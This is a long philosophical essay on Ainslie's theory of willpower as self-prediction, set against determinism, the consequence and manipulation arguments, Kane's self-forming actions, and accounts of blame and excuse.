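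Uri Maoz and colleagues (2019) compared decisions that mattered with decisions that didn't. On some trials, participants pressed a button to choose which of two charities might get $1,000. On others, each charity stood to get $500 whichever button they pressed. The usual readiness potential appeared before the meaningless presses, but was absent or much weaker before the choices that mattered. We may therefore learn little about a dieter's decision from Libet's results, and they don't refute Ainslie, because the process he describes takes place while the dieter is still making up her mind. If Libet's participants felt that they had initiated their movements, they felt this without having anything to bargain over, so the results don't support Ainslie either.

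A 2009 experiment by William Banks and Eve Isham is a bigger problem for a theory of accurate introspection. Participants pressed a button and heard a beep 5 to 60 milliseconds later, which made the press seem to happen later than it did. The later the beep, the later they said they had decided to press, although they had made the decision before hearing it. They seem to have partly inferred the time of their decision from what happened after it.

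The psychologist Daniel Wegner, who wrote *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002), argued that even the sense that an action was one's own is an inference. In a 1999 experiment with Thalia Wheatley, 51 students each shared control of a computer mouse with someone secretly working for the experimenters. The two moved a pointer over pictures of small objects and stopped it every half minute or so. Through headphones, the student heard words, some of which named objects on the screen. On some trials the accomplice forced the pointer to stop at the object named. Students rated how far they had intended each stop, from 0 to 100. Ratings of these forced stops averaged around 60 when the student had heard the word one or five seconds before the stop, but around 45 when the word came 30 seconds before or one second after. Wegner concluded that people feel they have willed an action when a matching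 thought comes just before it and they see no other cause.

The title overstates what the experiment showed. The students' situation was ambiguous, and their ratings were not far from the middle of the scale. Misjudging who stopped a shared mouse doesn't show that people's intentions never cause their actions, just as visual illusions don't show that people never see what is there. Alfred Mele has pointed to evidence that conscious plans affect what people do. In a 2006 review of 94 tests, Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran found that people were considerably more likely to reach a goal if they had decided exactly when and where they would act on it.

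Wegner's findings create a difficulty for Ainslie, even for those who reject the claim that conscious will is an illusion. Suppose a dieter thinks "I'll resist" and then resists. Her thought matched the action and came just before it, and the action had no other obvious cause, so Wegner would expect her to feel that she willed it. She would feel this whether or not her prediction had changed her incentives. The match could therefore produce the feeling of initiative, even if the feedback was present but contributed nothing to that feeling.

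### Who takes the initiative?

If a person is a population of interests, it isn't obvious who starts her actions. When the dieter eats the cake, her ice-cream and cake interests have won out over her diet interest. Did she start the action, or did part of her start it in spite of her?

Harry Frankfurt gave an influential answer to this kind of question in 1971. He imagined an addict who craves a drug but also wants the craving not to move him to act. If the addict takes the drug, Frankfurt held, the craving moves him against his own will, because he has sided with the desire not to act on it. On this view, a person's desires about which of her desires should win represent what she herself wants. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about desires is just one more competing desire unless something else gives it authority. Ainslie raises a similar objection when he asks what motivates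 a person's reflections on her motives.

Bratman gives the authority to a person's lasting policies, which he thinks can represent her better than a passing desire can. They include policies about which desires to treat as reasons for acting, such as giving no weight to the wish for revenge. By that standard, the dieter acts as herself when she refuses the cake and against herself when she eats it.

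Ainslie doesn't single out any one of a person's interests as the one that takes the initiative. He compares the traditional will to a canoeist in rapids, who uses skill and foresight to ride forces much stronger than herself but is made of different stuff. He wants to make the canoeist out of the rapids. He says that when a person learns to anticipate her own future tendencies along with the other currents, a pattern develops that people can recognise as a self. The whole pattern, which includes her interest in cake, takes the initiative.

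This avoids the problem Watson raised, but it seems to make a lapse as much the dieter's own doing as a refusal. That is probably right for someone who argued with herself and then accepted a poor excuse, and it may be why she feels ashamed. Ainslie can also explain why other lapses feel as if they happened to her. A person who has given up trying to resist in some setting has no confidence in her resistance left to lose by giving in, so her forecasts have no effect on her incentives. Without that feedback, she should feel carried along, which is how many addicts describe themselves. Frankfurt and Bratman would say she feels this way because she rejects the desire that moves her. Ainslie and Frankfurt should both expect a smoker who has stopped trying to quit but still hates smoking to feel passive, Ainslie because she has stopped bargaining and Frankfurt because she still disowns the craving.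 If she came to accept smoking and continued without any inner debate, Frankfurt would expect the passivity to disappear, but Ainslie's theory gives no reason why it should.

The commentary *The will* rejects the picture of competing interests or momentary selves, and this suggests a simpler solution. If one person is forecasting her own behaviour, then she takes the initiative, and we don't need to ask which interest or self does. Ainslie would object that this doesn't explain why she has to be wary of her own future preferences. But he could keep the conflict between her present and future preferences and attribute it to a single person.

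### Accurate introspection or consistent illusion

Bridgeman thought that hyperbolic theories leave the free-will paradox unsolved, and that free will "may be just a consistent illusion". Ainslie says instead that we get our conception of freedom by accurately introspecting a natural process. To decide between them, we have to separate three of Ainslie's claims: that recursive self-prediction occurs, that it causes the feeling of initiative, and that the feeling is true.

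Some evidence suggests that self-prediction affects people's choices. People become more patient when an experimenter tells them that today's choice predicts later ones, and people who quit smoking are more likely to relapse if they lose confidence after a first cigarette. Both findings could have other explanations, but it would be surprising if people's expectations of themselves never affected what they did.

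No experiment has tested whether self-prediction causes the feeling of initiative. Researchers could ask dieters to predict whether they will accept a dessert, then convince half of them that a choice made in a laboratory reveals nothing about how they will eat at home. Both groups would have a thought that matched their action, as Wegner requires, and would be equally free of outside pressure. If Ainslie is right, the dieters who still regarded the choice as a test of their diet should feel more strongly that they had started the action themselves. If both groups felt this equally, the feedback would contribute little to the feeling.

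Determinism is compatible with the dieter's feeling that her deliberation makes a difference. It would make her feeling false only if she also feels that nothing beforehand settled her choice. Most participants in the charity and button experiments thought that determinism would conflict with what they had felt. In an earlier survey, Eddy Nahmias and colleagues asked people to think of a difficult decision where they could say "I could have chosen otherwise". Most said they meant that they could have chosen otherwise only if something had been different, such as what came to mind. Deery and Nahmias conclude that the limited evidence gives some support to each description of the feeling.

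Deery and colleagues added a comparison that doesn't rule out Ainslie's reading of openness as ignorance, because it tested a different kind of ignorance. Before choosing a button, a separate group attended to the feeling of not knowing which one would pay the bonus. They tended to deny that determinism conflicted with this feeling, averaging 2.66 on the same scale. Ainslie's dieter doesn't know what she herself is about to do, and nobody asked these participants about that.

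The philosopher Terry Horgan thinks that people who report a conflict with determinism are misdescribing their experience. As Deery and Nahmias explain, he distinguishes between not experiencing a choice as determined and experiencing it as not determined. The dieter doesn't feel her upbringing or her brain chemistry pushing her towards the cake. But that doesn't mean she feels their absence, just as someone who can't see the back of a house doesn't see that the house has no back. Horgan believes that introspection can establish only that the causes don't appear in experience, and that people easily mistake this for experiencing that there are none. If he is right, the feeling of initiative could be accurate in a determined world, and Ainslie would not have to claim that people are wrong about their freedom.

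Ainslie, however, makes the more specific claim that people who feel free are perceiving recursive self-prediction. Yet many of the people he interviewed about their bad habits didn't recognise the process. He can reply that people may perceive a thing without knowing what it is, as they feel heat without knowing about molecules. Deery and Nahmias discuss a similar proposal about colour. Perhaps nothing is red in quite the simple way an apple looks red, but we can still call the experience accurate if the apple has whatever property normally causes people to see red. By that standard, a feeling of freedom is accurate if whatever normally causes it is present.

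This would mean the feeling isn't an illusion, but it wouldn't show that Ainslie has correctly identified what people perceive when they feel free. If the feeling's normal cause is a thought that matches the action, or the habit of treating one's choice as a free variable while planning, then they are accurately perceiving that cause instead. His claim about introspection therefore depends on his untested claim about what causes the feeling.

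## Objections from determinism

Ainslie thinks self-prediction is enough for free will, but it may not be, even if people who feel free are accurately perceiving that process. He wanted to reconcile the belief that pre-existing factors fully cause all events with the belief that they don't always cause a person's choices. He says people have misread the first belief as meaning that pre-existing factors cause everything "in linear fashion", which is false of anyone who predicts herself. Whether the second belief is true then depends on what counts as pre-existing.

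Ainslie uses "linear" to mean that incentives lead to choice without feedback. The dieter's guesses about whether she would resist formed only after she began to deliberate, so her incentives at the start of the evening don't alone determine her choice. But he concedes that whatever did determine it had earlier causes, so the same past and the same laws of nature would produce the same choice every time.

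This is a large concession, because a feedback loop is still a sequence of causes over time, in which each step fixes the next. The dieter's guess at one minute to nine changes her incentives, the new incentives change her next guess, and so on until she picks up the fork. A thermostat also works by feedback, and nobody thinks its behavior is free of prior causes. Ainslie has therefore kept the first belief and replaced the second with a weaker one, that the incentives present before someone deliberates don't always settle her choice. Incompatibilists can accept the weaker belief and still deny that she is free.

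### No control over the past or the laws

Tomis Kapitan's *A master argument for incompatibilism?* gives an informal version of the main argument that determinism rules out free will. If determinism is true, whatever happens is a consequence of past events and laws of nature that nobody controls. Nobody controls the consequences of those events and laws either, so people don't control their own actions.

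*No Easy Compatibilism* (Cyr and Gilley, 2025) explains the best-known form of this consequence argument, which is Peter van Inwagen's. He wrote "Np" to mean that p is true and that nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether p. By his rule Alpha, Np follows if p is logically necessary, and by his rule Beta, Nq follows from Np and N(if p, then q). Let P describe the whole state of the world before there were any people, let L be the laws of nature, and let Q be "the dieter ate the cake".

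1. Necessarily, if P and L are true, Q is true. (This is determinism.)
2. So necessarily, if P is true, then if L is true, Q is true. (This only rearranges step 1.)
3. N(if P, then if L, then Q). (From 2, by Alpha.)
4. NP. (Nobody has a choice about the distant past.)
5. N(if L, then Q). (From 3 and 4, by Beta.)
6. NL. (Nobody has a choice about the laws.)
7. NQ. (From 5 and 6, by Beta.)

The argument also applies to self-prediction. If Q is instead "at one minute to nine the dieter guessed that she would resist", the same steps show that she had no choice about the guess.

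Some critics attack the rules Alpha and Beta, which together imply that if nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about q, then nobody has a choice about "p and q". In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample. Suppose a woman could toss a coin but doesn't. She has no choice about its not landing heads, because if she had tossed it, it might have landed tails. Likewise, she has no choice about its not landing tails. But she has a choice about its landing neither way, since she could have tossed it. Van Inwagen accepted the example and redefined N to avoid it. Sekatskaya (2024), in *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities*, observes that objections to one version of the argument invite improved versions, whereas rejecting the fixity of the past or the laws works against every version.

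Compatibilists who reject step 4 say that if the dieter had refused the cake, the past would have been slightly different. Those who reject step 6 say that the laws of nature would have been slightly different. Neither group thinks that she can change the past or break a law of nature. Cyr and Gilley think both replies have a drawback, because people ordinarily treat the past and the laws of nature as limits on what they can do. On Sekatskaya's account, incompatibilists count a possible world as open to the dieter only if it has the same past and laws as ours, while classical compatibilists also count worlds that differ minimally from ours in the right way, for instance in her state of mind.

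Ainslie's theory explains which small differences matter. In the earlier illustration, a person who starts out 78 per cent confident of keeping her rule resists, while one who starts at 74 per cent gives in. The dieter who ate the cake might therefore have refused it if she had been slightly more confident, or if a particular excuse had not occurred to her. An addict who has stopped trying would abstain only if much more were different. Compatibilists can use the size of the difference to measure how nearly someone did otherwise. But a pendulum would also have swung differently if it had started from a slightly different place. To conclude that the dieter could have refused on the actual evening, we need the further premise that what she would have done on slightly different evenings is relevant to what she could do on this one. Ainslie doesn't argue for that premise.

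### Nobody chooses her starting point

Galen Strawson's argument doesn't depend on determinism:

1. A person does what she does, in her circumstances, because of the way she is.
2. To be ultimately responsible for what she does, she must be ultimately responsible for the way she is, at least in the mental respects that matter.
3. To be ultimately responsible for that, she must have chosen to be that way, and must have been ultimately responsible for the earlier self who chose.
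4. The same is true of the earlier self, and so on without end.
5. Therefore nobody is ultimately responsible for anything she does.

Strawson uses "ultimate responsibility" to mean being "absolutely, radically, buck-stoppingly responsible". In *Remaking responsibility*, Fost and Coventry (2013) quote his view that almost everyone believes they have it.

Bargaining with oneself is a way to shape one's own character, but this may not answer the objection. Each time a dieter refuses dessert, she gains confidence, which helps her refuse again. After a hundred refusals, that confidence is partly her own work. But she could keep her first resolution only because she already expected enough of herself to have something to lose by breaking it, and she owed that expectation to her temperament, her parents and luck.

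Feedback makes the problem worse by magnifying small differences that are due to luck. Two sisters might be alike except that one starts at 78 per cent confidence and the other at 74. The first resists, becomes more confident and resists again, while the second gives in and loses confidence. Ten years later, one may have a reliable will and the other may have given up trying, because of a difference of four percentage points that neither of them chose.

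Ainslie answers the objection from determinism by dismissing a true first cause as "cosmological fantasy". The philosopher Christian List (2024), in *Decision theory presupposes free will*, also sets aside what he calls "ultimate freedom", which would require control over the whole history of one's preferences, because he considers it unrealistically demanding. Fost and Coventry cite Roderick Chisholm, who took the opposing view that each of us, when we act, is "a prime mover unmoved".

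Strawson also thinks ultimate responsibility is impossible, so calling it a fantasy doesn't refute him. That reply would work only if people could do without ultimate responsibility, and Kane gives a reason to doubt that they can. In his Metanexus essay he imagines attending the trial of a young man who beat a robbery victim to death. At first we are angry with the young man. Then we hear about the neglect and abuse he suffered as a child, and some of our anger shifts to the people who mistreated him. We start to wonder, without needing any theory of the cosmos, whether those influences left anything for him to be responsible for.

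Daniel Dennett's reply is more helpful than Ainslie's. He compares the regress to an argument that there are no mammals. Every mammal has a mammal for a mother, but there have been only finitely many mammals, so the first would have had no mammal for a mother, which is a contradiction. The argument fails because it ignores gradual change. Dennett thinks responsibility can also develop gradually from beginnings that involve none. A five-year-old who keeps her first resolution deserves little credit for the confidence that helped her. She deserves more at forty, after revising her rules many times for reasons she can explain. This explains why we wonder at the trial how much responsibility is left. It doesn't give anyone ultimate responsibility or remove the luck that separated the sisters.

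### A will that someone else arranged

Derk Pereboom's manipulation argument begins with four stories in which Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists manipulate his brain directly. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, his community trained him rigorously when he was a child. In the last, he grew up normally in a world where determinism is true. According to a summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the core of the argument is that if Plum isn't responsible in the first story, and nothing relevant changes from one story to the next, he isn't responsible in the last.

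Demetriou (2010), in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, explains that Pereboom wants to show that someone could satisfy the most famous compatibilist conditions and still not be free. A similar story can test Ainslie's theory. Suppose an agency wants a girl to grow up to murder her uncle. It selects her as an embryo for a low k, so that distant rewards will matter a great deal to her. During her childhood it secretly removes temptations whenever she is about to give in, so her resolutions succeed and she grows up with unusual trust in herself. At thirty she decides to poison her uncle for his money. With the glass in her hand, she is frightened and doesn't know whether she will go through with it. But she has never backed out of anything, and she would trust herself less in future if she did so now, so she hands him the glass.

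In Ainslie's terms she has exercised her will. She wasn't sure what she would do, her forecasts changed her incentives, and nobody was controlling her at the time. The objection then runs:

1. She did not act freely, because the agency arranged the traits that led her to kill.
2. She doesn't differ in any relevant way from a woman who got the same traits from her genes and an ordinary upbringing.
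3. Therefore the ordinary woman would not act freely either.

A soft-line reply denies that the manipulated person is relevantly like the ordinary one. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) defends such a reply to Pereboom's first story, arguing that direct manipulation prevents Plum from acting intentionally at all. Ainslie could say something similar. If neuroscientists set a woman's forecasts from moment to moment, the forecasts would no longer respond to her record or her excuses, so she wouldn't be bargaining. In his paper on thought experiments, Ainslie reports Dennett's related complaint about A. J. Ayer, who had imagined implanting beliefs and desires in people. Dennett argued that the implants would have to override a person's normal ways of gathering and assessing information, so our intuitions about the case would concern imaginary creatures,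 not people.

The agency in the murder story deceived the woman, although it didn't override anything when she was thirty. She took her childhood successes as evidence of self-control when she had never faced the full temptation. The deception matters on Ainslie's theory because, if she discovered it, her record would be weaker evidence of her self-control and her confidence should fall. If she discovered only that someone had chosen her discount rate, her record would be as informative as before. A soft-line reply therefore works for the rigged successes but not for the chosen discount rate. A cleverer agency could avoid even this reply by giving her temptations she could just manage to resist, as a good parent might.

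Ainslie would need to answer the example of that agency with what philosophers call a hard-line reply, that the woman did act freely and the agency shares the blame. Michael McKenna gives this reply about Plum. Kane would object that people feel revulsion when they learn that others have manipulated them, and realise that they "were not their own persons". A compatibilist can explain the revulsion as anger at the manipulators, since people who learn that their genes shaped them have nobody to be angry with. But that explains only why the two discoveries feel different. Under Ainslie's theory, both women bargain in the same way, and the theory can't show whether bargaining is enough to make either of them free.

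### Is ignorance the same as ability?

Ainslie reads "I could have done otherwise" as "for all I knew, I might have done otherwise". Critics can reply that he has replaced an ability with a lack of knowledge:

1. To act freely, a person must be able to do otherwise.
2. Ainslie's process ensures only that nobody can be certain of her choice from knowing her incentives.
3. People can be uncertain what will happen even when only one thing can happen.
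4. Therefore the process doesn't ensure that she acts freely.

Cyr and Gilley make a similar charge against List and illustrate it with a video game. Either of two things seems possible to the player, but the underlying code now running leads to only one of them. Different code could have produced the same scene and led to the other outcome, but that code isn't running. A player who learned this would be right to conclude there was no genuine alternative. Likewise, the dieter's hopes and doubts may be compatible with either choice, while the state of her brain is compatible with only one.

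In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect, now called Laplace's demon, that knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it, so that "nothing would be uncertain" to it. Suppose the demon writes down at noon what a dieter will do at nine. She never hears about the note, and she deliberates exactly as she would have anyway. It is hard to see how the note could make her less free. Ainslie makes much the same point. The demon might know that her self-control is about to suffer a setback, but she doesn't, and she has to choose using her own imperfect forecast whether or not the demon exists.

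So a choice can be free even if someone else can predict it. But the test also counts against Ainslie, because if the demon's knowledge doesn't change what the dieter can do, neither does her own ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* agrees that it doesn't matter whether any demon actually predicts us. It says we are alarmed by the existence of "the strings of physical necessity" that link our every move to the distant past; those strings would exist whether or not anyone could detect them.

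The situation changes if the demon has to tell her its prediction. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019), the philosopher of physics Jenann Ismael describes a box that flashes red when fed the prediction "green", and green when fed "red". Such a box is easy to build and can be fully deterministic. Yet nobody who has to feed it their prediction can predict it correctly, because the prediction is one of the causes of what the box does.

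Ismael also argues that nothing inside the universe could be a Laplacean demon. However many past events a predictor knows about, they determine what happens next only if no other events could interfere. No predictor inside the universe could establish that, because according to relativity some of the influences on any later event have not yet had time to reach it.

The dieter isn't contrary like the box, so a revealed prediction can affect her differently. Suppose, as before, that she loses 15 units by resisting and her later choices are worth 22.7. She puts her chance of keeping her rule later at 10 per cent if she gives in tonight and, initially, at 74 per cent if she resists. She treats the demon's announcement as evidence of whether her rule is working, and the amounts by which she revises her estimate are invented.

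| What the demon tells her | Revised chance of keeping the rule if she resists | What she would lose by giving in | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 11.4 | Gives in |
| "You will resist" | 85% | 17.0 | Resists |
| "You will give in" | 60% | 11.4 | Gives in |

If the demon says nothing, her confidence slips and she gives in, as before. But if the demon announced that she would give in, or that she would resist, either announcement would come true. Her choice is determined, but partly by what she believes about it.

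Determinism also differs from fatalism. Monterosso's angel told a smoker that her future smoking was settled whatever she did today, which left her no reason to resist. A demon that knows only the laws of nature and the state of the world can't always promise that. It may know that she won't be smoking next month, but only because it knows she will refuse a cigarette today. If she smoked today because she thought next month was safe, she might relapse and prove the prediction wrong. Determinism therefore gives her no reason to stop bargaining with herself.

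None of this gives her the ability the critics have in mind. The box can defy any prediction it receives, and nobody would call it free. In *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, Syrakos (2024) argues that the puzzle about revealed predictions has no implications for determinism and shows only that nobody can predict something while acting to disprove the prediction.

Ainslie offers a better answer elsewhere in his chapter. He says that when people excuse themselves by saying they "could not have done otherwise", they mean that a constraint kept the act from being subject to motivation, not that the act was predetermined. On this reading, ability depends on what would have moved a person, not on what anyone knows. The dieter could have refused the cake if, for example, a friend's offer of $100 would have made her refuse.

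This is a real ability, and she could have it in a determined world. But it is an ability to act differently if her motives had been different, and *Mechanical Choices* (List 2022) argues that such a conditional ability doesn't provide a robust enough account of free will. An addict who has lost all confidence might resist if she trusted herself, but that is little use to her if she can't regain that trust. Ainslie can therefore answer the charge that he offers only ignorance, but he still has to say which changes in a person's motives count towards what she can actually do.

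### Self-forming actions without chance

Ainslie claims that people perform what Kane calls "self-forming actions" when their guesses about their choices change their incentives. For Kane, these are the choices by which people make themselves who they are, and they are the root of free will. His requirement of ultimate responsibility leads to the same regress as Strawson's argument, but he thinks the regress can stop. If a woman must be partly responsible for anything that is a sufficient cause of her action, some of her earlier actions must not have had sufficient causes. Only those actions have to be undetermined, and later ones can still be free when they follow from the character she has formed.

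In his Metanexus essay, Kane says that self-forming actions happen when people are torn, for instance between a strong present desire and a long-term goal. He describes a businesswoman who sees an assault on her way to an important meeting. She feels she should stop and call for help, but she is also ambitious and wants to go on. Kane suggests that each motive corresponds to a network of neurons with feedback loops, and that each network produces undetermined noise that the other has to overcome. Whichever network reaches the threshold for a choice, she succeeds in doing something she was trying to do, for reasons she endorses.

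Kane's account resembles Ainslie's in that someone struggles against temptation, feedback affects the result, and the result helps to shape the person she becomes. If "self-forming" meant only this, Ainslie's account would include it, and in more detail than Kane's. But if we could rerun the same evening a hundred times from exactly the same past, Ainslie's dieter would make the same choice every time, whereas Kane's businesswoman would sometimes stop and sometimes walk on. Kane would therefore reject Ainslie's version, since the sufficient causes of the dieter's choice still go back through her to a time before she was born.

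Kane could add chance to Ainslie's process. A tiny disturbance can tip a finely balanced decision, and Kane suggests that inner conflict causes chaos in the brain, making it sensitive to undetermined events in single neurons. Ainslie's argument that quantum chance averages out is weakest here, because a process that magnifies small differences may not average them out. In Erwin Schrödinger's thought experiment, a cat lives or dies depending on whether a single particle is emitted. The physicist Henry Stapp suggested that a few calcium ions might have similarly large effects in the brain, though whether they do is an empirical question.

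Even if they do, Ainslie's objection to Eccles still holds, because such theories make choices a matter of chance and so don't account for responsibility. Ainslie also reports that after the physicist Gerard 't Hooft constructed a deterministic model of subatomic activity, another physicist, Antoine Suarez, retorted that if 't Hooft was right, perhaps the big bang should have received his Nobel Prize. The joke depends on the assumption that people deserve no credit for determined achievements, which compatibilists deny. It is also hard to see why 't Hooft would deserve more credit if a stray calcium ion had led him to his discoveries.

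Kane replies that people can be responsible for succeeding even when chance might have made them fail. An undetermined event in an assassin's nerves might make his arm jerk, but if he hits his target he is responsible for the killing. A husband who swings his arm down on a glass table in a rage can't blame chance when it breaks, even if it might not have broken. But the assassin wanted only one outcome, whereas the businesswoman wanted both. If she helps in one rerun and walks on in another, nothing about her beforehand explains the difference. The dieter's choice does have an explanation, such as an excuse that occurred to her, though she didn't choose which excuses would occur to her. Ainslie can explain such a choice only by giving up the open future, which Kane keeps by leaving the difference unexplained. We can't tell by introspection whether Kane or Ainslie is right, since both women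 would be in suspense until they chose.

### What other compatibilists can add

Ainslie ends by saying, in a paraphrase of Dennett, that his own theory permits all the aspects of free will worth having. Dennett thinks that the ability to do otherwise in exactly the same circumstances isn't worth having. He discusses the philosopher J. L. Austin, who missed a short putt and insisted he could have holed it in precisely the same conditions. Dennett answers that to find out what a golfer can do, we should vary the conditions slightly and see how often the ball goes in. This supports the premise Ainslie needed against the consequence argument, that what the dieter does on slightly different evenings is relevant to what she could do. Under Ainslie's theory, the conditions to vary are her confidence, her excuses and the number of later choices she thinks are at stake.

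Kapitan argued in 1986 that someone can deliberate if her options are open relative to what she believes, even if she also believes in determinism. That is close to Ainslie's "for all I know". Ainslie's theory also explains why she may stay uncertain even when she knows her motives well. But Kapitan's argument shows only that determinists can deliberate without contradicting themselves, which they can do even when only one option is really possible.

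List sets a higher standard for free will. He requires that people act intentionally, control what they do, and have real alternatives. He thinks they could have real alternatives even if physics were deterministic. Different physical states can underlie the same psychological state and lead to different actions, so a complete psychological description of a person can leave more than one action open. List therefore argues in *What's wrong with the consequence argument* that van Inwagen confuses two levels of description, one for physics and one for people and their actions.

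Cyr and Gilley reply that only one of those physical states is actual, and it leads to only one action. They also see no confusion in combining the levels, since it makes sense to ask, for example, whether anyone had a choice about an electron being in a particle collider. *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, another critique of List, also argues that physical facts bear on what people can do.

Ainslie would face another difficulty in borrowing List's argument, which relies on psychology and economics explaining an action as a choice among options, whereas a model of the solar system describes how each state leads to the next. Ainslie's model gives the dieter options, but it also describes how her forecasts change from one state to the next through causes that he describes as fully determined. If he is right that the will is mechanistic, a complete psychological description of the dieter might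 leave only one action open to her. He could use List's argument only if something at the psychological level, such as which excuses come to mind, remained undetermined.

Ismael comes closest to Ainslie. In *The Paradox of Predictability* (2016), Ismael argues that the freedom to defy a revealed prediction is compatible with determinism. The 2019 paper goes further and, much like Velleman, treats a decision as a self-fulfilling prediction that the evidence doesn't settle. Once the dieter decides, her decision gives her new information about what will happen. Ismael adds that events in a person's causal past don't fix her decision until she makes it, because other influences can still reach her. An incompatibilist would answer that she has no more control over those influences than over the distant past.

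Ismael's answer to the consequence argument relies on a view of the laws of nature. Evans (2024), in *Architects of Our Own Experience*, explains that Ismael regards these laws as patterns to which people's actions contribute, not as forces that compel those actions. If this view is right, step 6 is less obvious than it looks. But no discovery about willpower could establish the view, because it is a claim about the nature of laws.

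Ainslie's contribution begins with failures of will, which Ismael mentions only briefly. A decision to raise one's hand is a good guide to what will happen, but such failures make a decision about how much to exercise this month a weaker one. Ismael measures a decision's effectiveness by what a person can expect to happen, given that she has made it. The p and q of the bargaining example are expectations of this kind, and in Ainslie's theory they are also motives, which explains how a resolution made in the afternoon can still influence the dieter at nine. They also limit her, because she can't rely on a resolution she doesn't expect to keep.

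Ainslie's theory adds substantially to compatibilism but doesn't replace its philosophical premises. He concluded modestly in 2013 that determinism is consistent with more elements of free will than people had assumed. In an earlier chapter, he says that self-prediction "removes the sting from determinism" by making choices unpredictable and giving people the experience of initiating them. That may reassure someone who feared that determinism made her deliberation pointless, but not someone who, like Kane, objects to there being only one possible future, because Ainslie agrees that there is only one.

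## Self-blame, blame of others and responsibility

Moral responsibility is the last of Ainslie's three requirements for a free choice. Since he accepts determinism, he can't say that wrongdoers deserve blame because they might have acted differently given the same past. He argues instead that self-blame comes first and that people blame others by extending it to them. He thinks philosophers are wrong to start from the question of when people may blame one another and to treat self-blame as a by-product.

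### The cost of letting oneself down

According to the usual explanation, parents blame a child for breaking rules, and the child gradually learns to blame herself, even when nobody is watching. On this view, guilt is a leftover fear of other people's disapproval. Ainslie agrees that children learn rules from their parents, but he points out that many of those rules also protect a child from choices she would regret. As she learns to escape her parents' attention, she has her own reason to keep the useful rules, and something of her own to lose by breaking them.

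In the earlier numerical example, a person who took a treat could expect to lose 18.2 units of confidence, or 2.3 with a good excuse. Suppose a dieter eats some cake at a party, thinking that the party is a good excuse. The next morning the excuse looks feeble, and she finds that she has lost the full 18.2 units. She may call what she feels guilt or chagrin. In Ainslie's view, the loss of confidence is itself her punishment for eating the cake, and she doesn't decide to impose it.

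Now suppose a neuroscientist proves to her that she was always going to eat the cake. This doesn't make her any more likely to keep her diet next week, so it doesn't restore her confidence. Learning that her host had lied about what was in the cake would restore it, because eating the cake would then not be evidence about her self-control. Ainslie's other valid excuses work in the same way. She might not have known what she was doing or realised that her rule applied, she might have had a more important reason to break it, or she might have been constrained so that her motives played no part in the act. Determinism doesn't work as an excuse of this kind because it applies equally to the evenings when she refused cake.

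### Extending self-blame to other people

Ainslie sums up his account of social blame as "I blame her because in her shoes I would blame myself." An observer who blames someone perceives a loss that has already happened, as the dieter does the morning after the party. Ainslie isn't sure what the observer loses. It might be trust, some sort of credit, or the ability to empathise with the offender.

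He contrasts this with Daniel Dennett's view in *Elbow Room* (1984) that people hold one another responsible because doing so encourages good behaviour. Dennett's view is compatible with determinism, since the prospect of blame can be one of the causes of a choice. Ainslie objects that it leaves out desert and conflicts with the common opinion that punishing someone just to make an example of her is unfair. Research on punishment supports him. Someone concerned with deterrence should punish crimes more harshly if the culprits usually escape, but in 2002 Kevin Carlsmith, John Darley and Paul Robinson found that the sentences people recommended depended on how serious a crime was, and hardly at all on how difficult such crimes were to detect.

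Threats can also weaken self-control. Ainslie and Monterosso give the example of a college that trusts students not to cheat in exams and then brings in supervisors. A student's rule may change from never cheating to not cheating when she might get caught. She then has less self-trust at stake, and may cheat more often if the supervision is poor.

Peter Strawson gave a different account in his 1962 lecture "Freedom and Resentment". He held that resentment and gratitude are responses to the ill will or goodwill that people show us. An excuse works by showing that there was no ill will, for example that someone trod on our foot because she was pushed. He counted guilt among these ingrained reactions but didn't derive resentment from it. Ainslie accepts that the reactions are robust and tries to explain where they come from.

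His derivation helps explain why victims often want more than an apology. A wrongdoer who gives something up as a penance shows that she can't defect again without losing something, which gives others some reason to trust her. People can restore their trust in themselves in the same way.

Strawson's account better explains why people blame others for only some of their lapses. A woman may reproach herself for breaking her diet but think nothing of it when a friend breaks his. If he steals from her, she resents him immediately, without having to imagine how she would feel as a thief. Unlike the broken diet, the theft had a victim. Ainslie allows that people value others' welfare for its own sake, so harming someone can also be a lapse by the wrongdoer's own standards. But in that case the harm explains much of the blame that he attributes to lost self-trust.

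It is also doubtful whether self-blame comes first in childhood. In a 2008 experiment by Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues, three-year-olds objected when a puppet broke the rules of a game. Children that young have had little practice at making and keeping resolutions, so they don't seem to need a history of bargaining with themselves to criticise others. Ainslie's order might still describe how adults come to think that someone deserves blame.

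### What people accept as an excuse

Research on excuses suggests that people are often lenient towards someone whose misbehaviour had a lasting cause, though they would be hard on that person if they judged purely by what an act predicts. In *Explaining Away Responsibility*, Monterosso, Royzman and Schwartz (2005) gave college students and suburban residents short descriptions of people who had behaved badly, each with an explanation. Some explanations were physiological, such as a chemical imbalance in the brain, and others concerned experience, such as having abusive parents. The researchers also varied how commonly people with that background behaved the same way, and whether the threat of punishment could deter the behaviour.

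Participants excused people more when the explanation for their behaviour was physiological than when it was based on experience. They were more likely to describe the behaviour as "automatic" and less likely to mention willpower or character. Uniformity and deterrence had smaller effects, and deterrence made a significant difference only when the explanation was physiological. Monterosso had found much the same in his 1997 doctoral research, which used examples such as overeating and violent outbursts. Participants in that research favoured shorter prison sentences or more generous health coverage for people whose behaviour was explained physiologically, even though the descriptions stated that these people could weigh the consequences of their actions.

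These results count against deterrence as an account of how people assign blame, because people should then have cared most about whether the behaviour could be deterred. They are also awkward for Ainslie, because a chemical imbalance may predict future outbursts just as well as an abusive childhood does, giving an observer equal reason to expect more trouble. To explain the difference, he has to say that blame reflects a loss of trust in someone's will, not in her behaviour generally. Participants' comments about willpower fit that reading. But he also thinks the participants were mistaken, because every motive has a physical basis and a brain scan can show ordinary decisions taking place. A physiological explanation therefore doesn't show that a person couldn't respond to incentives.

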